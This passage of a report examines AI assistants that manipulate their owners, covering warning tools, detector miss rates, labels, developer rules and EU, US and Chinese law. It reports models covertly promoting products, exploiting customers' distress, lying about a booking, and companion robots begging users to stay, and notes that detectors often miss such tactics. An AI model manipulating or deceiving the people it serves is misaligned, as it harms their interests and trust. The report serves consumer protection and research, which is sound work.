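The display lowered people's opinion of the adviser more than their willingness to follow its advice. On a seven-point scale, trust in the adviser's good intentions was 3.5 with the display and 5.0 without it, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. People's intention to act on the advice was 0.52 standard deviations lower with the display, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone acted.

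Even with the display, people offered no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28 per cent and challenged the adviser's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. People who resisted less moved further towards the adviser's aim, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the tags and how much from the notice, which told people that the chatbot might manipulate them. Testing a group that saw only the notice would have shown this. Another group should have used DISARM with an honest adviser, to test whether the display makes people reject good advice. The tags also came from the adviser's own record of which tactic it was about to use, which a provider that hides its aims would not hand over.

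### Why people may notice and still go along

A tool that warns an owner about pressure from an assistant can raise his awareness without changing his choice, because he may still not know which option is better. If he learns that the assistant is pushing coffee B, he still has to work out whether coffee A is better value. He may also decide that the assistant is biased but right. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it.

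In the AI Watchdog experiment, how often people noticed manipulation was also a poor guide to how often they resisted it. People flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other pattern, 14 per cent of the time, yet accepted 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged flattery only 4 per cent of the time and accepted 77 per cent of the suggestions that came with it. The dismissable warning changed people's choices with no measurable rise in noticing. A provider that evaluates a warning by asking owners whether they noticed manipulation could therefore drop a useful warning like this one, or keep one that raises awareness without changing choices.

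A warning probably helps more if it also gives the owner something to do. For a purchase, it could open a list of three alternatives with prices, or hold the order until the next morning. Smith and colleagues add that the safest response may be to leave the conversation, and that a good warning display may wrongly reassure people that it is safe to stay.

### How often detectors miss manipulation

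A warning tool that can't see the assistant's plans has to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

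In a hackathon paper, *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested whether a language model could detect manipulative AI assistants. The model missed some manipulative assistants and wrongly flagged some that weren't. The test used generated conversations between simulated users and assistants, a fifth of which were instructed to lead the user to a bad decision. The model summarised what each speaker seemed to want, then judged whether the assistant was manipulative, either with a yes or no or with a score from 0 to 10 and a cut-off at 2.

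| Detector | Manipulative cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1,077 of 1,472 (73%) | 15 of 6,520 (0.2%) |
| Score | 295 of 1,472 (20%) | 129 of 6,520 (2%) |

The score looks much better, but the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off that worked best on these same conversations, so the score would probably be worse on new ones. The yes-or-no detector missed 48 per cent of manipulative cases about money and 82 per cent of those about careers. Assistants that planned their strategy before speaking got lower manipulation scores, even though the simulated users accepted their advice more often, so the most effective manipulators may be the hardest to catch.

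Jiang and colleagues gave detectors the harder task of telling ordinary sales pitches from ones that exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as anxiety or money trouble. Guessing would have been right half the time. General-purpose language models averaged at most 62 per cent. Small models trained for the task reached 79 per cent from the reply alone and 83 per cent when they could also read the customer's message.

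Those trained detectors missed more exploitative pitches when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability. For commercial models, they missed 14 to 30 per cent in such cases, compared with 3 to 10 per cent when the customer had said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because comforting and exploitative sentences use many of the same words. A detector is therefore most likely to fail an owner who tells his assistant that he is worried or short of money. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

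They had even more trouble telling whether a business had instructed the assistant to push a product. When the instructions said to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, detectors trained on open sales goals did little better than guessing. Two people who tried 50 such cases were right 56 and 66 per cent of the time. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals helped a lot. These results come from single replies in invented scenarios. Language models supplied the labels, though human annotators mostly agreed with them.

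*CogManip* (2026) compares a language model's manipulation scores with human ratings of 1,680 conversations and reports a correlation of 0.459. It calls this strong evidence that the model is a reliable judge. That seems generous, because at that correlation one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The human raters also used the scale very differently from one another, so the model's errors don't explain all of the disagreement.

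### How many of 100 manipulative messages still succeed

The AI Watchdog warning cut acceptance from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent, a relative reduction of about 25 per cent. If 60 of 100 manipulative messages succeeded against an unprotected owner, a figure invented for this example, an equally effective warning would reduce that to 45. Given the experiment's uncertainty, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 53.

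That reduction already takes missed messages into account, because the detector missed about 13 per cent of the manipulative messages in the group that could dismiss the warning. Subtracting the misses again would count them twice. To estimate the result with a different detector, one has to work out the effect of a warning that actually appears. If people accepted the suggestions that came without a warning at the unprotected rate, each warning that appeared cut acceptance by 25 ÷ 0.87, or about 29 per cent. The number of messages that still succeed is then

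60 × (1 − 0.29 × share of messages detected)

| Detector | Missed, of 100 | Still succeed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 60 |
| Pi and colleagues, yes or no | 73 | 55 |
| Jiang and colleagues, highest miss rate for vulnerable customers | 30 | 48 |
| Pi and colleagues, score | 20 | 46 |
| AI Watchdog in use | 13 | 45 |
| Perfect detector | 0 | 43 |

Replacing the worst of these detectors with a perfect one would stop only 12 more messages. The other 43 succeed even though the owner sees a warning, so a warning that people act on would help more than better detection.

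False alarms limit how long a tool stays useful. AI Watchdog's detector flagged about 4 of the 18 replies that had no scripted dark pattern. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages at home are manipulative. A detector with that error rate would give about 9 correct warnings and 224 false ones. The score-based detector would give about 8 correct and 20 false, and the yes-or-no detector about 3 correct and 2 false. Few owners would tolerate 224 false alarms, and research on security warnings shows that people stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly. A sensible compromise is to use a sensitive detector only when the owner is about to spend money or share private information, and one that gives fewer false alarms the rest of the time.

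Anyone buying such a tool should ask how accurate it is in use. AI Watchdog's detector agreed with the script 92 per cent of the time when the researchers selected it and about 80 per cent in the experiment. Buyers should also ask where the detector runs, because it has to read every conversation, and a company that ran it centrally could learn which owners are easiest to steer. The researchers hosted the prototype themselves but say a finished version should run on the owner's device.

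### Authorship labels and lessons beforehand

Labelling a message as AI-written is easy, but there is little sign that it protects anyone. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved support by nearly 10 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 95 per cent of people who saw the label believed it.

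*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, reports that people often rate arguments as less persuasive when a label attributes them to AI. The findings may be compatible, because people can rate an argument lower and still change their minds after reading it. An owner already knows that his assistant is an AI, so he would learn more from a label that names whoever pays for a recommendation. But when Salvi and colleagues tested "Sponsored" labels, they found no clear effect on purchases either.

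Teaching people beforehand looks more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people read a general warning before a language model tried to change their minds, and others didn't. The warning helped protect people against persuasion. One experiment added a group that also learned the model's specific motives. The experiments tested political persuasion rather than shopping.

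Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments in which teaching people about misinformation tactics helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which lessons about emotional manipulation helped people recognise the tactics, but improved their judgement of what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. An owner who learns the tactics should therefore also adopt a checking habit, such as looking up one price before agreeing to anything.

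### What developers promise

The companies that make the underlying models have published their own rules. They revise these documents, so anyone who relies on one should note its date.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. The rule against pursuing the assistant's own agenda leaves a gap for household assistants, because a hidden sales goal usually belongs to the business that deploys the model.

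Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers that case more directly. It allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against those users' interests, for example with false urgency.

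Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses a much larger danger. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. An assistant could influence minor purchases, such as coffee, across a whole country and remain well below this threshold.

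The companies do most of the checking themselves, through their own tests and the reports they publish with new models. Experiments like the study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind can inform Google DeepMind's threshold. Outsiders can also test behaviour, and their results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the models that followed instructions to promote books covertly in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, though Anthropic released that model before publishing the constitution.

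Jiang and colleagues ran a broader outside check of OpenAI's and Google's models. When the instructions openly stated a sales goal, the Gemini models promoted the product in 87 to 91 per cent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did so in 67 per cent, GPT-5.4-mini in 31 per cent and GPT-6.1-sol in at most about 2 per cent. Promoting a product isn't manipulation in itself, but the newest Gemini model they tested was also about 20 percentage points more likely to use a customer's distress or money worries as a reason to buy than to use a matching statement that the customer was calm or well off. GPT-5.4-mini became less likely to exploit money worries. The differences suggest that developers can train this behaviour out, so an owner has reason to ask which model his assistant runs on, and to ask again after an update.

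### Testing a protection before relying on it

An owner can test most settings by trying to break them. He can ask for something that costs more than the spending limit, then split the same order into two cheaper ones. He can check whether a visitor's voice, or an order placed through the phone app, bypasses the confirmation step. He can tell the assistant to stop talking and count how many more times it speaks. He can also load his exported data into a rival assistant to see whether it can reorder his usual coffee. He should repeat these tests after each major update.

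A provider or consumer group testing a warning tool needs four groups of owners. Two groups would use an assistant that pushes an assigned product, and two would use an honest assistant. In each pair, only one group would have the tool. Comparing the two groups whose assistant pushes a product would show how many steered purchases the tool prevents, and comparing the two with an honest assistant would show how many good suggestions it makes people reject. To detect a fall from 60 to 45 per cent in steered purchases, as in the worked example, the test would need about 170 owners in each group. It should last long enough for owners to get used to the warnings.

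## Applying the law on manipulation

An owner with evidence of steering can also complain to a regulator or go to court, but what he has to prove depends on the law he uses. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Consumer law has no such requirement, so it fits the coffee example much better.

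### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that he makes one he would not otherwise have made.
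3. This causes significant harm to him or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm. It does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because such vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions, but they don't bind the courts. They call for a narrow reading of the bans because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

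The guidelines settle two of the philosophers' disputes for legal purposes. The ban can cover influence that people notice but can't resist, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on how a system can learn to manipulate in training. The model that lied about a booking in Williams and colleagues' experiment could therefore meet the first condition, although nobody told it to lie.

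The law makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider took proper precautions. For example, a chatbot's factual errors may not count as deception if the provider warned users about them and built in safeguards. A provider could use this defence if its assistant wrongly said that the usual coffee was out of stock. But the defence would look weak if a tester moved the commission to another brand and the assistant's false claims then favoured that brand.

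### Why the coffee default probably falls short

It is doubtful that an assistant meets even the first condition if it orders the more expensive coffee by default and never mentions the commission. The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and an assistant that says only "I've ordered your coffee" has said nothing false. Their closest example is probably misdirection, drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. The guidelines also state that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

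The second condition is easier to argue about with data. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may affect the person's behaviour. An authority only has to prove that the technique was likely to change behaviour, not that it did. It normally considers the average member of the affected group, but it can consider one individual if the manipulation was personalised. A provider's own randomised comparison of two defaults would be good evidence of an effect. The provider would reply that any owner could have named another brand, so their ability to decide was intact.

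Harm is the biggest obstacle. If the default coffee costs €2 more a bag and the owner gets two bags a month, he loses €48 a year. The guidelines require the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and €48 a year probably isn't for most people, even if the total across all owners is large. If the default led 27 more owners in every hundred to buy this coffee, as in the experiments on defaults, a provider with a million customers would cost them about €13 million a year in total. Scale is one of the factors the guidelines list, along with severity, cumulative effects, the person's vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone.

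The argument would be stronger if the assistant chose expensive defaults for everything a poor pensioner bought. An extra €40 a month could leave him unable to afford heating, and under the guidelines, a loss most people could absorb may be significant for a vulnerable person. Point (b) might then apply if the assistant was exploiting his age or poverty. The guidelines' examples are more extreme, such as a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments and costs them much of their savings.

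### A companion robot under the same ban

Suppose an 82-year-old widower lives with a robot that tells him it will be lonely when he says goodnight. After a year, he talks to it for three hours a day and has stopped seeing his friends.

The guidelines give the similar example of a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it. The robot's pleas could therefore meet the first condition. Whether they materially distort his behaviour depends on which behaviour the complaint is about. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people for only about 82 extra seconds, which is surely too little to count as material distortion. Giving up his friends would be a substantial change, but the complainant would have to link it to the robot.

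The harm in the guidelines' example is also severe and could include suicidal behaviour and danger to others. The guidelines allow for psychological harm that builds up slowly and is hard to see at first, but they set no threshold for loneliness or lost company. The provider isn't responsible for harm from outside causes that it couldn't reasonably foresee, so it might blame the man's bereavement. The four-week trials found small average effects, but an authority would need evidence about this man, such as a record of his visits and calls from before the robot arrived.

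Old age counts as a vulnerability under point (b), but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under point (a). The guidelines mention a robot that forces older people to do things against their will and seriously damages their mental health, but add that the ban doesn't affect assistive robots in general. They are stricter about children, and warn that a system that simulates emotions may distort a child's understanding of human relationships.

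As a private user, the widower has no duties under the Act, but the robot's maker and the developer of the model it runs on do. Under the guidelines, developers should build in safeguards and forbid banned uses in their contracts, and businesses should not bypass those safeguards. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

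### What consumer law and the Digital Services Act add

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, also applies to AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the directive's main tests, which the proposed act largely repeats. A business misleads by omission if it leaves out information that the average consumer needs, or hides its commercial intent, and this is likely to change the consumer's decision about a purchase. This test does not require proof of significant harm.

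In the coffee example, the test is whether knowing about the commission would change what an average owner buys. A provider could find out by telling a random half of its customers about the commission and comparing their orders with the other half's. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair also includes search results that hide payment for a higher ranking. Hiding the commission would be unfair under that rule if a spoken order counted as a search and the commission counted as payment for ranking, but a court might reject either point.

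The directive also forbids aggressive practices, which include harassment and undue influence that significantly impair a consumer's choice. This could cover a robot that begs a lonely owner to renew his subscription. It might also cover the pleas at bedtime, because the Commission's 2021 guidance treats a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law provides little remedy for the widower's lost friendships, however, because they aren't a purchase.

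The Digital Services Act's rule against dark patterns probably adds nothing to the coffee example. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the article applies only to platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. A hidden commission on coffee is a commercial practice, so the older directive covers it whether or not the assistant belongs to a platform.

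### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), to replace the directive. Its explanatory memorandum says that the old rules predate the attention economy, personalisation and digital subscriptions. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated 4 December, notes that the proposal still has to go through the EU's legislative procedure. Parliament and the member states can change it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

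Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that sells to consumers online, and it would cover spoken interfaces. According to Legal 500, the list of banned dark patterns includes defaults that treat silence as consent to pay for extra items, another quantity or a different product. An assistant that added filters to a coffee order would probably break this rule. An assistant that chose an expensive brand when the owner hadn't named one might not break it, because it didn't replace anything the owner asked for.

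Article 26 covers assistants that buy things, including software that automatically reorders household supplies. At first use, the provider would have to ask the owner whether he wants to confirm every purchase, some purchases (such as those above a price he sets) or none. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes an exception. If the provider is paid for proposing a purchase or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the assistant would have to disclose this and get the owner's confirmation, even if he chose to confirm no purchases.

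The rule would end the silent coffee default. It might not change many orders, because owners would still hear a labelled offer, such as "We earn a commission on this one. Shall I order it?", and labels had no clear effect on purchases in the bookshop experiment. William Fry thinks the rule may also stop a retailer's assistant from ever buying the retailer's own products without asking. Article 26 does not cover financial services, where bad advice is hard to spot.

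The proposal doesn't say who pays when an assistant misunderstands an order, so national law would decide. William Fry adds that it doesn't address sellers who manipulate the assistant, for instance through instructions hidden on a product page. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use AI agents.

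Article 17 would let owners of a companion robot switch off features that encourage excessive use, including simulated relationships and persistent prompts to keep talking. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament object to making people opt out. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, called it a "historic mistake". The research on defaults supports the critics. An owner who is attached to his robot may also be the least likely to look for the setting.

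Enforcement would also change. The Commission could investigate large companies itself and fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* explains that this power would cover only breaches likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states that together have two thirds of the EU's population. Inspectors could make test purchases and require explanations of algorithms, which would give them evidence that an owner can't get, such as what the provider rewards in training.

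### The United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies instead on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decisions. A hidden commission could meet that test, particularly if the assistant presents its choice as impartial.

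A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The €13 million that customers lose on coffee would therefore count for more than it does under the AI Act, though the provider could argue that owners can avoid the loss by naming a brand. The same statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which makes a case about the companion robot harder.

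In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots, with a focus on children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, and they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

Several states have passed laws on companion chatbots, including Washington and Oregon in 2026. The earlier laws of New York and California are mainly about disclosure and suicide prevention. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires providers to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure when a reasonable person could be misled. It also requires providers to regularly remind users they know are minors to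 take a break. Both laws require providers to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. In California, people injured by a breach can sue for damages.

California's SB 243 excludes a stand-alone voice assistant that neither keeps up a relationship over time nor tends to provoke emotional responses. This exempts a speaker that sets timers, but probably not a talkative robot that remembers its owner's late wife. Neither California nor New York bans emotional manipulation as such. Under New York's law, a robot that reminds its owner every three hours that it isn't human could still beg him to stay. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

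Two American court cases dealt with related questions, but neither decided whether an AI system had manipulated its user. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI's developer and Google proceed after her son's suicide. In 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had obtained against the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity. According to William Fry, the court reasoned that the user directing such an agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The court did not consider whether the agent served its user honestly.

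### China

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, in effect since 15 July 2026, address companionship more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation and from using "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make dependence or replacing human contact a design goal. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companions from obstructing users who want to leave.

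A robot that pleaded with its owner at bedtime would probably have broken that last rule, and nobody would have had to prove significant harm. Anyone applying the rules now should check these points against the final text, since regulators can change a draft before adopting it.

### A duty of loyalty

All these laws list things a provider must not do. Some legal scholars would instead require providers to act in the user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer must. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe such duties because people depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and can't check what they do. He thought the duties should be narrower than a doctor's. By contrast, Woodrow Hartzog argued in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) that the FTC was the best regulator for household robots and could adapt its existing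 powers to them. He later worked with Neil Richards on a duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data.

Under a duty of loyalty, the provider would be in breach because it chose the coffee brand for its own gain, whether the owner lost €48 or nothing. William Fry describes the conflict rule in Article 26 as a duty of loyalty turned into a product requirement. An assistant that earned commission would have to ask the owner before buying, while one funded by subscriptions could buy on its own. The rule is weaker than a lawyer's duty, though, because a provider could keep recommending whatever paid it best as long as it said so and the owner agreed.

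Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, what is good for shareholders may be bad for users, and the directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy while leaving their business model unchanged.

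Balkin replies that directors have to pursue profit within the law. They may not poison a river to please shareholders, and a statute requiring loyalty to users would limit them in the same way. That seems right about company law, but it doesn't answer the worry about vagueness. A law that only told providers to act in users' "best interests" would let a coffee seller argue that its customers like the expensive brand. A ban on taking commission from sellers would be much easier to enforce, though it might raise the price of the assistant.

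A law that imposes a duty of loyalty must also specify who is owed it. If a daughter buys a robot for her father and sets it to press him about his pills, she and her father may want different things. Doctors have long faced this problem with relatives who pay the bills, and their rule is to put the patient first. A law on household assistants could adopt the same rule for the person the assistant serves, with exceptions for children and for adults who can't decide for themselves.
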